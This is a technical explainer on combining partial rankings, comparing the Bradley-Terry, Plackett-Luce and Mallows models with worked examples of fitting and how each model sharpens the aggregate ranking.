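# Combining partial rankings with the Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce and Mallows models, and how the model affects the sharpness of the result

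## Partial rankings and the task of combining them

Rank aggregation means combining several rankings of the same items into one. It goes back at least to eighteenth-century France, where Borda proposed it as a way of running elections (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, *Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation*, 2021). It is now used in web search, genomics, recommender systems and the training of language models on human judgements.

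In most of these settings, nobody ranks everything. Suppose three people judge six answers to a question, A to F. Ruth reads four and ranks them ABCD, best first. Sam reads three and ranks them CAB. Vera reads the last three and ranks them DEF. The task is to combine these rankings into a single ordering of all six answers.

Parts of the combined ranking look easy. Ruth and Sam both put A above B. Ruth puts D below A, B and C, and Vera puts E and F below D, which suggests an ordering that ends in DEF, although nobody compared F with A. C is harder to place because Ruth puts it below A and B, while Sam puts it above both.

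An evaluator is a person or other source that supplies one ranking. A partial ranking is an ordering that leaves out some items or leaves some pairs undecided. The aggregate ranking is the single ordering of all the items that results from combining the evaluators' rankings. The number of items is m and the number of evaluators is K, so the example has m = 6 and K = 3.

### What a partial ranking contains

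*Group Decision Making with Partial Preferences* (Lu, 2015) treats a partial ranking as a set of pairwise comparisons, including those that follow by transitivity (if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C). A full ordering fits the partial ranking if it agrees with every comparison in the set. Six items have 720 possible orderings, and the fewer of them that fit a given kind of partial ranking, the more information that kind provides.

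| Kind of report | Example | Comparisons | Full orderings that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked subset | C, then A, then B; the rest unseen | 3 | 120 |
| Top-k list (here k = 2) | C is the best of all six, A the next best | 9 | 24 |
| Single pair | A above B | 1 | 360 |
| Choice | A is the best of A, B and C | 2 | 240 |
| List with ties | A first, B and C equal second | 2, and one tie | 240, if the tie may break either way |

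Real inputs mix these kinds. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, imagine four friends choosing among four restaurants: one ranks all four, one names a top two, one ranks three and knows nothing about the fourth, and one can only pick a favourite out of three. Some reports fit none of the standard kinds. If a person says only that A beats B and that C beats B, A and C are left unordered, so the report is neither a top-k list nor a ranked subset. Terminology also varies between authors, and *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* uses "partial rankings" only for rankings with ties.

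A ranked subset and a top-k list are both short lists, and they differ only in what the missing items mean. Someone who names a top two out of six has considered the other four and found them worse. Sam never saw D, E or F, so their absence from Sam's list carries no information about their quality. Yoo, Escobedo and Skolfield (2018), in *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings*, therefore do not assume that unranked items are tied with each other, or that they are better or worse than the ranked ones. They consider this neutral treatment especially prudent when there are so many items that each judge can evaluate only a few.

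If an analyst instead puts every unranked item in the example in joint last place, Ruth's report becomes ABCD with E and F tied below, and Vera's becomes DEF with A, B and C tied below. The two reports now contradict each other on nine of the fifteen pairs, even though Ruth and Vera ranked only D in common and so never disagreed.

Treating the missing items as tied with one another is also a mistake, though a smaller one, because a tie means somebody compared B and C and judged them equal. *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* contrasts such coequal items with incomparable ones, which are "like apples and oranges".

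The last-place convention can be useful. *Space reduction techniques for the 3-wise Kemeny problem* (2023) adopts it for elections, on the reasonable assumption that voters focus on a few favourites and care little about the rest. PrefLib, a public library of preference data, keeps both versions. For the 2002 election in Dublin North, with 43,942 voters and 12 candidates, it has one file of the incomplete ballots and another with the unranked candidates placed last. PrefLib's *Format Specification* calls the second file "imbued", meaning that extra information has been added to the data.

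### Counting disagreements

The Kendall distance between two rankings is the number of item pairs that they order differently. Take ABC against CAB. Both put A above B. They reverse A and C, and they reverse B and C. The distance is therefore 2 out of a possible 3, or 0.67 when normalised, meaning divided by the number of pairs. If σ(i) is the position of item i in the ranking σ, then

d(σ, τ) = the number of pairs i < j for which (σ(i) − σ(j)) × (τ(i) − τ(j)) < 0.

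The product is negative exactly when the two rankings put i and j in opposite orders. The distance ranges from 0 for identical rankings to m(m − 1)/2 for exact reversals, which is 15 for six items.

Lu compares a partial ranking with a full one by counting the comparisons in the partial ranking that the full one reverses. For two partial rankings, one distance that Yoo and colleagues favour uses only the items both contain, and equals zero if they share fewer than two. A pair that one ranking ties and the other orders counts as half a disagreement.

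An obvious way to combine rankings is to choose the ordering with the smallest total distance to the inputs, known as the Kemeny ranking. For Ruth, Sam and Vera, three orderings tie with a total of 2, and every other ordering has a larger total. ABCDEF contradicts only Sam, twice; CABDEF contradicts only Ruth, twice; and ACBDEF contradicts Ruth and Sam once each.

Dividing each person's contradictions by the number of pairs that person ranked, six for Ruth and three for Sam, breaks the tie. The totals become 0.67 for ABCDEF, 0.5 for ACBDEF and 0.33 for CABDEF, so Sam's order wins. Yoo and colleagues defend the division because it gives people equal voting power. Without it, a few judges who rank many items can override a large majority who rank few. That is a good argument if the goal is to be fair to people, but if the goal is to find the best answer, it is less clear why one of Sam's comparisons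 should count twice as much as one of Ruth's.

### Two aims behind one formula

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes two views of voting. In the first, people have different preferences, and voting is a way to reach a compromise. In the second, some candidates really are better than others, and each ballot is a noisy estimate of which ones.

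In the eighteenth century, Condorcet assumed that there is a correct order and that a voter orders any two candidates correctly with some probability p greater than one half. Ruth, Sam and Vera made six, three and three comparisons, 12 in total. If the true order were ABCDEF, ten of these would be right and two wrong. With independent errors, the probability of exactly these reports would then be p¹⁰(1 − p)², which is about 0.0043 at p = 0.8. If the true order contradicted three of the comparisons, the probability at the same p would be a quarter as large.

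Maximum likelihood means choosing the hypothesis under which the observed data would have been most probable. In Condorcet's model, each additional contradiction multiplies an ordering's likelihood by (1 − p)/p, which is less than one, so the ordering with the highest likelihood is the one with the fewest contradictions, which is the Kemeny ranking. Condorcet solved the cases of two and three candidates, and Peyton Young proved the general result two centuries later. An ordering's likelihood is the probability of the votes given that ordering, not the probability that the ordering is correct. The ordering with the highest likelihood is also the most probable one if all orderings were equally probable before anyone voted.

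Young (1988) cautions in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that an item preferred to every other by a majority is not always the one most likely to be best. In some situations, Borda's rule, which ranks items by their average position, estimates the best item more accurately.

The Kemeny ranking can also be read as a summary of the inputs, without assuming that a true ranking exists. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the ranking nearest to the inputs on average, and notes that this coincides with the maximum likelihood estimate under a Mallows model. The same calculation therefore gives both the summary and the estimate. If the result is read as an estimate, the three-way tie means that somebody misjudged C and that three people are too few to show who. More evaluators of the same kind would probably break the tie. If the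 result is read as a summary, the tie may reflect the fact that people want different things, in which case more evaluators would measure the split better without removing it. The choice among the tied orderings then also becomes a question of fairness, since choosing ACBDEF overrules Ruth and Sam once each, while choosing either of the other two orderings overrules one person twice.

Some voting rules cannot be maximum likelihood estimators of a true ordering, at least when the votes are independent reports with the same kind of error. If one ordering is the most likely truth given each of two batches of ballots, it must also be the most likely given both together, because the likelihoods multiply. The Bucklin rule, which ranks candidates by how far down the ballots one must read before more than half the voters have named them, fails this test. Conitzer and Sandholm construct a batch of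 three ballots and a batch of four for which Bucklin produces ABCDE each time, but it ranks B first when all seven ballots are combined.

The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes annotators who supply evidence from annotators who, as representatives of a population, have authority to settle how a system should behave. (In a third role, extension, annotators apply the designers' own views to new cases.) If annotators are reporting on a fact, their agreement is reassuring and their disagreement suggests error, but a representative panel has no particular reason to agree. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, write that the assumption of a ground truth "may be fundamentally flawed" where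 opinions legitimately differ, and give AI alignment as their example.

Both aims require the reports to contain real judgements, and no aggregation formula can make up for reports that don't. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many don't, because people also answer when they have no opinion or have only made one up on the spot. When they filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

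### Probability and energy

A probability model of rankings gives every possible ordering a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. Setting each probability freely for six items would take 719 numbers, far more than three short lists could determine, so practical models use only a few. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a score and uses the scores to calculate how often one item beats another. The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking from the top by drawing one item at a time, and the Mallows model makes rankings less probable the further they are from a central ranking.

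Energy puts such models on a common footing. It is a penalty on a full ranking, written E(σ), and the probability of the ranking is proportional to e to the minus energy:

P(σ) = e^(−E(σ)) / Σ e^(−E(τ)), with the sum running over all m! orderings τ.

Orderings with lower energy are more probable, and only differences in energy matter, because a constant added to every energy cancels. Suppose the energy of an ordering is the number of comparisons it contradicts. The three tied orderings have energy 2 and are equally probable. An ordering with energy 3 is about 37% as probable as each of them, and FEDCBA, with energy 10, is roughly 3,000 times less probable. Multiplying every energy by ten, with the same data, keeps the orderings in the same places from best to worst but moves almost all of the probability onto the three at the top.

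Hao and Austerweil (2025), in *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)*, use energies in this way on a medical problem where the evaluators are diseases. Each disease supplies the order in which certain biomarkers become abnormal. One disease might give the order amyloid, tau, cognitive decline, shrinkage of the hippocampus; another might give white matter lesions, shrinkage of the hippocampus, cognitive decline. The aggregate is the order in a patient who has both diseases. Some joint orders are more plausible than others, and how much more depends on the model that defines the energy.

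The sharpness of the result may also depend on the overlap and conflict among the input rankings. Overlap is the share of all items that appear in at least two input rankings, which is four out of six in the example. Conflict is the average normalised Kendall distance between pairs of input rankings, measured on the items they share.

If a fitted model puts most of its probability on a few similar orderings, repeated draws from it will give nearly the same ranking each time. Otherwise, the draws will vary widely. Berker and colleagues propose using a related kind of stability to choose an aggregation rule. They split the evaluators at random into two groups and take the rule whose outputs for the two groups differ least. They have to exclude rules that treat items unequally, because a rule that always returned ABCDEF would be perfectly consistent. If an analyst fits two models to the same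 partial rankings, and one returns nearly the same ordering on every draw while the other varies, which model should the analyst believe?

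## The Bradley-Terry model of pairwise comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model is the oldest of the three, and it gives probabilities for pairs of items, not for rankings. To apply it to reports like Ruth's and Sam's, an analyst has to split each ranking into pairs, fit the model to the pairs, and then build probabilities for full rankings from the fitted scores. Splitting the rankings makes the evidence look stronger than it is, and the last step makes the result sharper than the pairwise probabilities.

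### The model

Each item i has a score s_i, which can be any number, and a weight w_i = e^(s_i), which is always positive. The probability that i comes out above j in a single comparison is

P(i above j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))).

An item with twice the weight of another wins two comparisons in three, and an item with four times the weight wins four in five. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so the analyst must choose their scale by convention. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) sets their geometric mean to 1, which makes an item's weight equal to its odds of beating an average item.

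Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 to rate chess players from tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect more than a dozen derivations and list uses from wine tasting to the development of language models. One of the simplest derivations, which I. J. Good gave in 1955, requires that odds multiply, so if A is a 2:1 favourite over B and B is a 2:1 favourite over C, then A must be a 4:1 favourite over C. This requirement is also the model's main restriction, because it means the model cannot represent an item that does well in general but loses to one particular rival.

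The best-known alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, assumes that evaluators perceive each item's quality with a normally distributed error and prefer whichever item seems better at the time. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two models usually give very similar fits.

### Fitting the weights

Suppose that A beats B in two of three comparisons, B beats C in two of three, and A beats C in four of five. Let W_i be the number of comparisons that item i wins, and n_ij the number of comparisons between i and j. Each win of i over j adds s_i − log(w_i + w_j) to the logarithm of the likelihood, so the total is

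log L = Σ W_i s_i − Σ n_ij log(w_i + w_j),

where the first sum runs over items and the second over pairs. Setting the derivative with respect to s_i to zero gives

W_i = Σ n_ij w_i / (w_i + w_j), with the sum running over all j other than i.

The right-hand side is the number of wins that the model predicts for item i, so at the maximum, every item's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Weights of 4:2:1 meet this condition because they predict the observed totals of 3 × 2/3 + 5 × 4/5 = 6 wins for A, 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 = 3 for B, and 3 × 1/3 + 5 × 1/5 = 2 for C.

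The weights also reproduce all three proportions exactly, but only because the invented data satisfy Good's rule. If A had beaten C in three of five comparisons, no weights could have matched all three proportions, and the fit would have been a compromise among them.

With more items there is usually no formula for the solution, and the analyst has to approach it in steps. Zermelo's method starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly replaces each one by

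new w_i = W_i / Σ [n_ij / (w_i + w_j)].

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why this works. Each round maximises a simpler function that never exceeds the log-likelihood and equals it at the current weights, so no round can lower the likelihood. The weights converge to a single answer if a finite estimate exists.

Zermelo's method is slow. Newman groups the terms of the same equation differently and obtains

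new w_i = Σ [c_ij w_j / (w_i + w_j)] / Σ [c_ji / (w_i + w_j)],

where c_ij is the number of times i beats j. In some of Newman's tests this was more than a hundred times faster. The difference already shows in the three-item example, starting from equal weights and updating A, B and C in turn:

| Rounds | Zermelo's method, A : B : C | Newman's method, A : B : C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 : 1.90 : 1 | 3.74 : 2.18 : 1 |
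| 2 | 3.40 : 2.13 : 1 | 4.04 : 1.98 : 1 |
| Limit | 4 : 2 : 1 | 4 : 2 : 1 |

Newman's method updates the weights in turn. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, prove that it may fail to converge if the analyst instead computes all the new weights at once from the old ones. When both methods converge, they reach the same weights, so the choice between them affects computing time but not the sharpness of the aggregate.

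### Splitting rankings into pairs

A ranking of k items contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Ruth's ranking ABCD becomes six comparisons: A above B, A above C, A above D, B above C, B above D and C above D. Hao and Austerweil fit their Bradley-Terry variant to such comparisons. They count how often each biomarker precedes each of the others across all the input rankings, then maximise the likelihood of those counts.

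That likelihood is a product over comparisons, which, as Hunter notes, is correct only if the outcomes are independent. Independence is a fair approximation for chess games, but it is false for pairs taken from one ranking. Once Sam has put C above A and A above B, C has to be above B, so the third pair adds no information. Three independent comparisons of A, B and C have eight possible outcomes, and two of these are cycles (such as A above B, B above C, C above A) that a ranking cannot contain.

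If evaluators order k about equally good items at random, the number of items that a given item beats in one ranking has variance (k² − 1)/12. Under independent comparisons the variance would be (k − 1)/4, which is smaller by a factor of (k + 1)/3. The true variance of the fitted scores exceeds the variance calculated by assuming independence by the same factor. For rankings of ten items the factor is 11/3, so the 45 pairs in each ranking determine the scores about as precisely as 12 independent comparisons would, and the calculated standard errors are about half as large as they should be.

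This overcounting does not in itself change the estimates. Entering every comparison twice, for example, leaves the maximum of the likelihood in the same place and only increases the apparent precision. The estimates do change when some evaluators rank many more items than others. A ranking of ten items supplies 15 times as many pairs as a ranking of three, but by the calculation above it is worth only about five and a half times as much, so long rankings get too much influence. Yoo and colleagues divide each evaluator's pairs by their number to equalise voting power. If the aim is to estimate a true order, this overcorrects, because a ranking of ten then counts for no more than a ranking of three.

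Comparisons by one person may also be related because they reflect the same tastes. If Ruth likes short answers, all six of her comparisons will lean towards them. *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* (2017) points out that Zermelo's tournament had no individual assessors, and that data from assessors can contain contradictions both because people differ from one another and because each person is sometimes inconsistent. The ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood treats both as the same random noise.

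### When the fit amounts to counting wins

The log-likelihood depends on the outcomes only through the win totals W_i, so who beat whom makes no difference once those totals and the number of times each pair met are fixed. For example, if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results still leaves each item with one win from the three, and the fitted weights stay the same. Hamilton and colleagues present this as a property that singles out the model, because if comparisons are independent given the items' strengths, and win totals carry all the information about those strengths, then the pair probabilities must have the Bradley-Terry form.

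If every pair meets equally often, the fitted order is the order by number of wins. Suppose items i and j have fitted strengths w_i > w_j. The model predicts that i beats each third item more often than j does, and that i beats j more often than not, so it predicts more wins for i. At the maximum of the likelihood, each item's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so i won more.

When every evaluator ranks all m items, every pair is compared equally often, once per evaluator. An item in position r of a ranking beats the m − r items below it, and its Borda score is the sum of these wins over all evaluators. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives the same order as Borda's rule.

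The Bradley-Terry ranking can differ from the Kemeny ranking. In an example from Hamilton and colleagues, five teams each play every other team once, and the results agree with the order ABCDE except that E beats A. The Kemeny ranking is ABCDE, which contradicts only that result. The Bradley-Terry weights are 7.57 for both A and B, 2.75 for C, and 1 for both D and E. A and B tie because they have three wins each, even though A beat B, and D and E tie because they have one win each, even though D beat E.

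For A, B and C in the running example, by contrast, the Bradley-Terry fit gives a single order, while the Kemeny method left ABC, CAB and ACB tied. Ruth and Sam each compared all three. A has three wins in their comparisons, C has two and B has one, so the fitted order is ACB, with weights of about 2.1, 1 and 0.5.

The equivalence with counting wins fails when evaluators compare some pairs more often than others, as they nearly always do with partial rankings. In the example with weights 4:2:1, if evaluators had compared B with C thirty times and B had won twenty, the proportions would be the same and so would the weights. But A would have 6 wins, B 21 and C 11, so ranking by wins would put A last even though it has the largest weight.

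Using the share of comparisons won would fix that example but not others. In the reports from Ruth, Sam and Vera, D wins two comparisons out of five and E wins one out of two, so E has the higher share. Yet the only person who compared them put D first. D lost only to A, B and C, which E was never compared with. The Bradley-Terry likelihood accounts for the strength of each item's opponents and favours D over E. For these reports, however, it keeps rising as the scores move apart, so no finite scores maximise it.

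Hunter found the same effect in the 2002 NASCAR season, in which 87 drivers each entered between one and 36 races. Hunter fitted the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to races. Mike Bliss, who finished fourteenth in his only race, received a higher score than Mark Martin, whose average place over 36 races was about twelfth. The standard errors were large enough to leave their order uncertain.

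### From pairs back to full rankings

The fitted weights give an order, but to measure how sharp the aggregate is, one needs a probability for every possible order. An obvious way to get one is to multiply the probabilities of all the pairs that a ranking implies. For ABC the product is

[w_A / (w_A + w_B)] × [w_A / (w_A + w_C)] × [w_B / (w_B + w_C)].

The numerator is w_A² × w_B. The denominator contains one factor for each pair of items, so it is the same for all six orderings. These products do not add up to one, because independent comparisons can also produce cycles. Dividing each product by the sum of all six turns them into probabilities, and the common denominator cancels.

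The same happens with any number of items. An item in position σ(i) is above m − σ(i) others, so its weight appears that many times in the numerator, and

P(σ) is proportional to the product over all items of w_i^(m − σ(i)).

The Mallows-Bradley-Terry model has the energy E(σ) = −Σ (m − σ(i)) s_i, which is lowest when the items are in order of their scores. Colin Mallows proposed the model in 1957, and *Probability models on rankings* (Critchlow, Fligner and Verducci, 1991) surveys it along with other paired-comparison models. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, describes the process behind it. An evaluator privately compares every pair of items, independently, and reports the ranking if the results are consistent. If they contain a cycle, the evaluator discards them all and starts again.

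Marden also warns that the probability of finding i above j in the reported ranking is not the probability w_i / (w_i + w_j) that went into the model. For example, if A, B and C have weights 4:2:1, then out of 90 rounds of three comparisons each, on average 74 yield a ranking and 16 yield a cycle. A beats B in 60 of the 90 rounds and loses in 30. The two possible cycles are equally probable, and A beats B in only one of them, so discarding the cycles removes 8 wins and 8 losses. That leaves A ahead of B in 52 of 74 rounds, or 70%, compared with the Bradley-Terry probability of 67%. Removing equal numbers of wins and losses always increases the favourite's share, and for A against C it rises from 80% to 86%.

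The exponents also make the model steeper as lists get longer. Exchanging two items r places apart in a ranking changes its probability by a factor of (w_i / w_j)^r. In a list of ten, if the first item has twice the weight of the last, the ranking is 2⁹ = 512 times as probable as the one with those two exchanged. In a direct comparison, the same weights give odds of only 2:1.

Fitting this model directly to rankings takes a lot of computation, because the normalising sum has m! terms and changes with the weights. For the 18 biomarkers from which Hao and Austerweil draw their rankings, it could have more than 6 × 10¹⁵ terms. Sawadogo, Lafon and Dossou-Gbété (2019), in *Combining MM-Algorithms and MCMC Procedures ...*, instead use random samples to estimate the quantities they need. Their sampler repeatedly proposes swapping two items in a ranking and accepts or rejects the swap according to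 the ratio of the two rankings' probabilities. The normalising sum cancels in this ratio. They applied the method to 32 consumers' rankings of four salad dressings from most to least tart. One dressing received a weight of 0.72, and the other three received 0.16, 0.06 and 0.06.

Hao and Austerweil also avoid the sum in the fitting, because they estimate the scores from the separate pairs. They then sample full rankings using the energy, so the weights are fitted under one model and used in another. If evaluators put A above B two thirds of the time, weights fitted to the pairs reproduce that proportion, but the sampled rankings put A above B more often. A direct fit to complete rankings would compensate by making the weights closer together. With the two-stage method, part of the agreement among the sampled rankings comes from how the analyst combined the pairs, and it would appear even if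 the evaluators were no more decided than the pair probabilities indicate.

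## The Plackett-Luce model of choosing one item at a time

The Plackett-Luce model gives probabilities for whole rankings directly, rather than assembling them from pairs. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the evaluator chooses the best item from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At each step, an item's chance of being chosen is proportional to its weight.

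With weights 4:2:1 for A, B and C, the evaluator chooses A first with probability 4/7, and then B over C with probability 2/3. So P(ABC) = 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or 38%. For a ranking that puts item i₁ first, i₂ second and so on,

P(σ) = the product, for r = 1 to m − 1, of w_{i_r} / (w_{i_r} + w_{i_{r+1}} + … + w_{i_m}).

With two items, the Plackett-Luce formula is the Bradley-Terry formula. The probabilities of all m! rankings sum to one without renormalising because the choice probabilities at each step sum to one. Ragain and Ugander (2018) prove in *Choosing to Rank* that this holds for any choice rule, provided the evaluator works from the top of the list down or from the bottom up.

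Apart from a constant, the energy of a ranking is the sum over r of log(w_{i_r} + … + w_{i_m}). It is lowest when the items are in decreasing order of weight, because the remaining weight then shrinks fastest.

The same weights give a less sharp distribution here than in the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model, where ABC has probability 43%. The difference grows with the length of the list. If one of ten items has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, a ranking with that item first is 10 times as probable as one with it last under Plackett-Luce, compared with 512 times under Mallows-Bradley-Terry.

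### Luce's axiom and the race between items

Duncan Luce derived the choice probabilities in 1959 from one axiom, that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is available. If people choose A four times as often as C when B is present, they must also do so without B. The axiom covers only single choices. As Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen note in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, Luce needed a separate postulate to get from choices to rankings. Robin Plackett arrived at the same formula in 1975. According to *Plackett-Luce Model for Learning-to-Rank Task* (2019), he applied it to betting on horses.

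The model is also equivalent to a race in which each item finishes after a random time drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/w_i, and the ranking is the order of finishing. However long the race has lasted, the chance that a remaining item finishes in the next instant is proportional to its weight. Item i therefore wins with probability proportional to w_i, and the race among the others then continues as if it had just begun.

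Taking minus the logarithm of each time turns the race into a random utility model, in which an evaluator perceives each item's score with some error and ranks the items by their perceived scores. The errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, whereas the Thurstone-Mosteller model uses normal errors. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Plackett-Luce Mixtures from Partial Preferences*, credit this account to Yellott.

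### Rankings that leave items out

Removing a horse from this race does not change the times of the others, so the probability of a ranked subset has the same form whichever items the evaluator left out. A finishes ahead of C in ABC, ACB and BAC, which have probabilities 40/105, 20/105 and 24/105. The total is 84/105, or 4/5, the same as in a race between A and C alone. In the Mallows-Bradley-Terry model, including B raises this probability to 86%.

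For an evaluator who ranks k items and has not seen the rest, the likelihood is

the product, for r = 1 to k − 1, of w_{i_r} / (w_{i_r} + … + w_{i_k}).

For an evaluator who names the top k of all m items, it is

the product, for r = 1 to k, of w_{i_r} / (total weight of all items not yet placed).

The two formulas differ in their denominators. Suppose D, E and F each have weight 1, alongside 4:2:1 for A, B and C. Sam's CAB has probability 1/7 × 4/6 = 9.5% as a ranked subset. As a top-three list it has probability 1/10 × 4/9 × 2/5 = 1.8%, because A, B and C must also rank above D, E and F. An analyst who uses the second formula for Sam's report will lower the weights of D, E and F, even though Sam never read them. The choice of software may determine which formula is used. PlackettLuce, a package for the R statistics language, accepts ranked subsets but not top-k lists, while another package,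 PLMIX, accepts only top-k lists.

If the evaluators report independently, the analyst multiplies their likelihoods and can mix ranked subsets, top-k lists and single choices. Other partial rankings are harder because the analyst must add the probabilities of all the full orderings that match the report. If someone says only that A beats B and C beats B, the matching orderings are ACB and CAB, and their probabilities sum to 2/7. Multiplying the two pair probabilities would give 2/9, which is too low because both comparisons depend on the same impression of B. With many items the sum can become too long to compute, so Liu and colleagues draw random full orderings that match each report and fit the model to those.

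The formula for ranked subsets also assumes that which items are missing does not depend on the ranking. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) shows what happens when this assumption fails. Evaluators rank three items with weights 14:5:1, but the analyst receives only the top two and treats them as an ordinary pair. The middle item beats the weakest in 83% of the full rankings but in only 56% of the pairs that contain both, because the analyst sees the weakest item only when it ranks unusually high. The top-k formula removes this bias by counting the missing item as ranked below the other two.

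Sometimes nobody knows which formula applies, because nobody knows which items the evaluator considered. A person who names two favourite films out of thousands, for example, has not considered them all. *When the Universe is Too Big* (2024) proves that even if we knew the exact probability of every list and the score of every item, we could not work out how often people consider each item. The analyst therefore needs other evidence of which items the evaluators considered.

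### Adding a near-copy

Luce's axiom makes missing items easy to handle, but it fails when items resemble each other. Suppose evaluators are evenly split between answers A and B, and somebody adds A′, which is A with one word changed. If evaluators are also evenly split between A′ and each of the other two, the model must give all three the same weight, so B's chance of first place falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But the evaluators who preferred B to A have no reason to change their minds, so one would expect B to keep half of the first places while A and A′ share the other half.

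In random utility terms, the model's mistake is to assume that Ruth's errors on different items are independent. Whatever makes her overrate A will make her overrate A′ too, so the two should nearly always be neighbours in her ranking, but the model puts B between them a third of the time.

The effect of adding A′, a copy of A, depends on what evaluators report. Suppose that half of them rank B first, half rank it last, and each half is evenly split over whether A or A′ ranks higher. Fitting Plackett-Luce to these complete rankings gives B 0.78 times the weight of A, so the copy has helped A. If the evaluators name only their favourites, the fit gives B twice the weight of A, so the copy has hurt A. A Bradley-Terry fit to the pairs in the complete rankings gives all three items equal weight.

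*Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023) reports widespread dissatisfaction with the axiom and mentions a well-liked alternative, Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects, in which a person repeatedly picks a desirable feature and discards the items that lack it. Ragain and Ugander kept the sequence of choices but let an item's appeal depend on what else was available. Their models predicted held-out rankings better than Plackett-Luce did on data from elections, sushi preferences, car races and search results. The advantage was small for first place and much larger for later places, where Plackett-Luce assumes that earlier choices don't affect the odds among the remaining items.

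### Choosing the best first or the worst first

An evaluator could also build a ranking from the bottom, by repeatedly discarding the worst remaining item with probability proportional to 1/w_i. This gives the same probability for every pair as choosing the best first, but not for every ranking. With weights 4:2:1, the probabilities are:

| Ranking | Best first (Plackett-Luce) | Worst first | Mallows-Bradley-Terry |
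|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 38.1% | 38.1% | 43.2% |
| ACB | 19.0% | 22.9% | 21.6% |
| BAC | 22.9% | 19.0% | 21.6% |
| BCA | 5.7% | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| CAB | 9.5% | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| CBA | 4.8% | 4.8% | 2.7% |

The two procedures always give the same probabilities for rankings of two items, so pair data cannot show which one evaluators follow. With three or more items, the probabilities match only if all the weights are equal, and the choice of procedure affects the fit. Ruth ranked three items ABC and Sam ranked them CAB. Fitting these two rankings best first gives A, C and B weights in the ratio 2.8 : 1 : 0.8, so A is well ahead and the other two are close. Fitting them worst first gives 1.3 : 1 : 0.4, so A and C are close and B is well behind. The order is ACB both times, as it was in the Bradley-Terry fit, where the ratio was 2.1 : 1 : 0.5.

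The best-first fit puts B so close to C because it counts choices. C's first place in Sam's list and B's second place in Ruth's each count as one choice won, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit counts C's first place as two wins. Plackett-Luce seems the natural model for people who look for favourites, but the worst-first version is more suitable for people who begin by throwing out the bad answers.

### Fitting the weights

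Hunter's algorithm extends Zermelo's method from pairs to choices. Each round replaces every weight by

new w_i = (number of choices that i wins) / Σ [1 / (total weight of the items available)],

where the sum runs over every choice in which i was available. For Ruth's ABC and Sam's CAB, the ratio A : C : B is 2.0 : 1 : 0.70 after one round from equal weights and 2.5 : 1 : 0.75 after two, on the way to 2.8 : 1 : 0.8. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends Newman's alternative update to this model as well.

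*Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) instead estimates the weights using a random walk between items. Each time an evaluator chooses item i from a set, the rate of moving to i from every other item in the set increases by one divided by the size of the set. The walk spends the most time on items that are often chosen over strong alternatives, and the share of time it spends on each item is the estimate of that item's weight. This is called a spectral method because the shares form an eigenvector of the matrix of rates.

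A single calculation gives 2.1 : 1 : 0.43 for Ruth and Sam. This is an approximation, because dividing by the size of the set treats all the available items as equally strong. Repeatedly dividing by their total estimated weight instead leads to the maximum likelihood estimate. The second round gives 2.7 : 1 : 0.72.

How much time this saves depends on the data. On 36 NASCAR races, the repeated spectral method needed three rounds and Hunter's algorithm four. On 1.1 million comparisons of YouTube videos, the spectral method needed 12 rounds and took seven minutes, while Hunter's algorithm needed 8,680 and took more than six hours. Maystre and Grossglauser suspect that Hunter's algorithm slows down when the comparisons connect the items poorly, since each update for an item i uses only the items that have been compared with i.

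Neither method can produce finite scores when no finite scores fit the data best. This happens with the full reports of Ruth, Sam and Vera, because nobody ranked D, E or F above A, B or C. To avoid the problem, PlackettLuce by default adds wins and losses between each item and an imaginary item of fixed weight. These additions act like a prior belief that all items are equally good and pull the scores together, so the sharpness of an aggregate from sparse data depends partly on the number of imaginary results.

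### Fitting the model through pairs

An analyst can also split the rankings into pairs and estimate the Plackett-Luce weights from those. This is fast, and it is valid in principle because the model implies Bradley-Terry probabilities for every pair. But the analyst has to choose the pairs carefully, because some ways of selecting them make the estimator inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge to the true weights as the number of evaluators grows.

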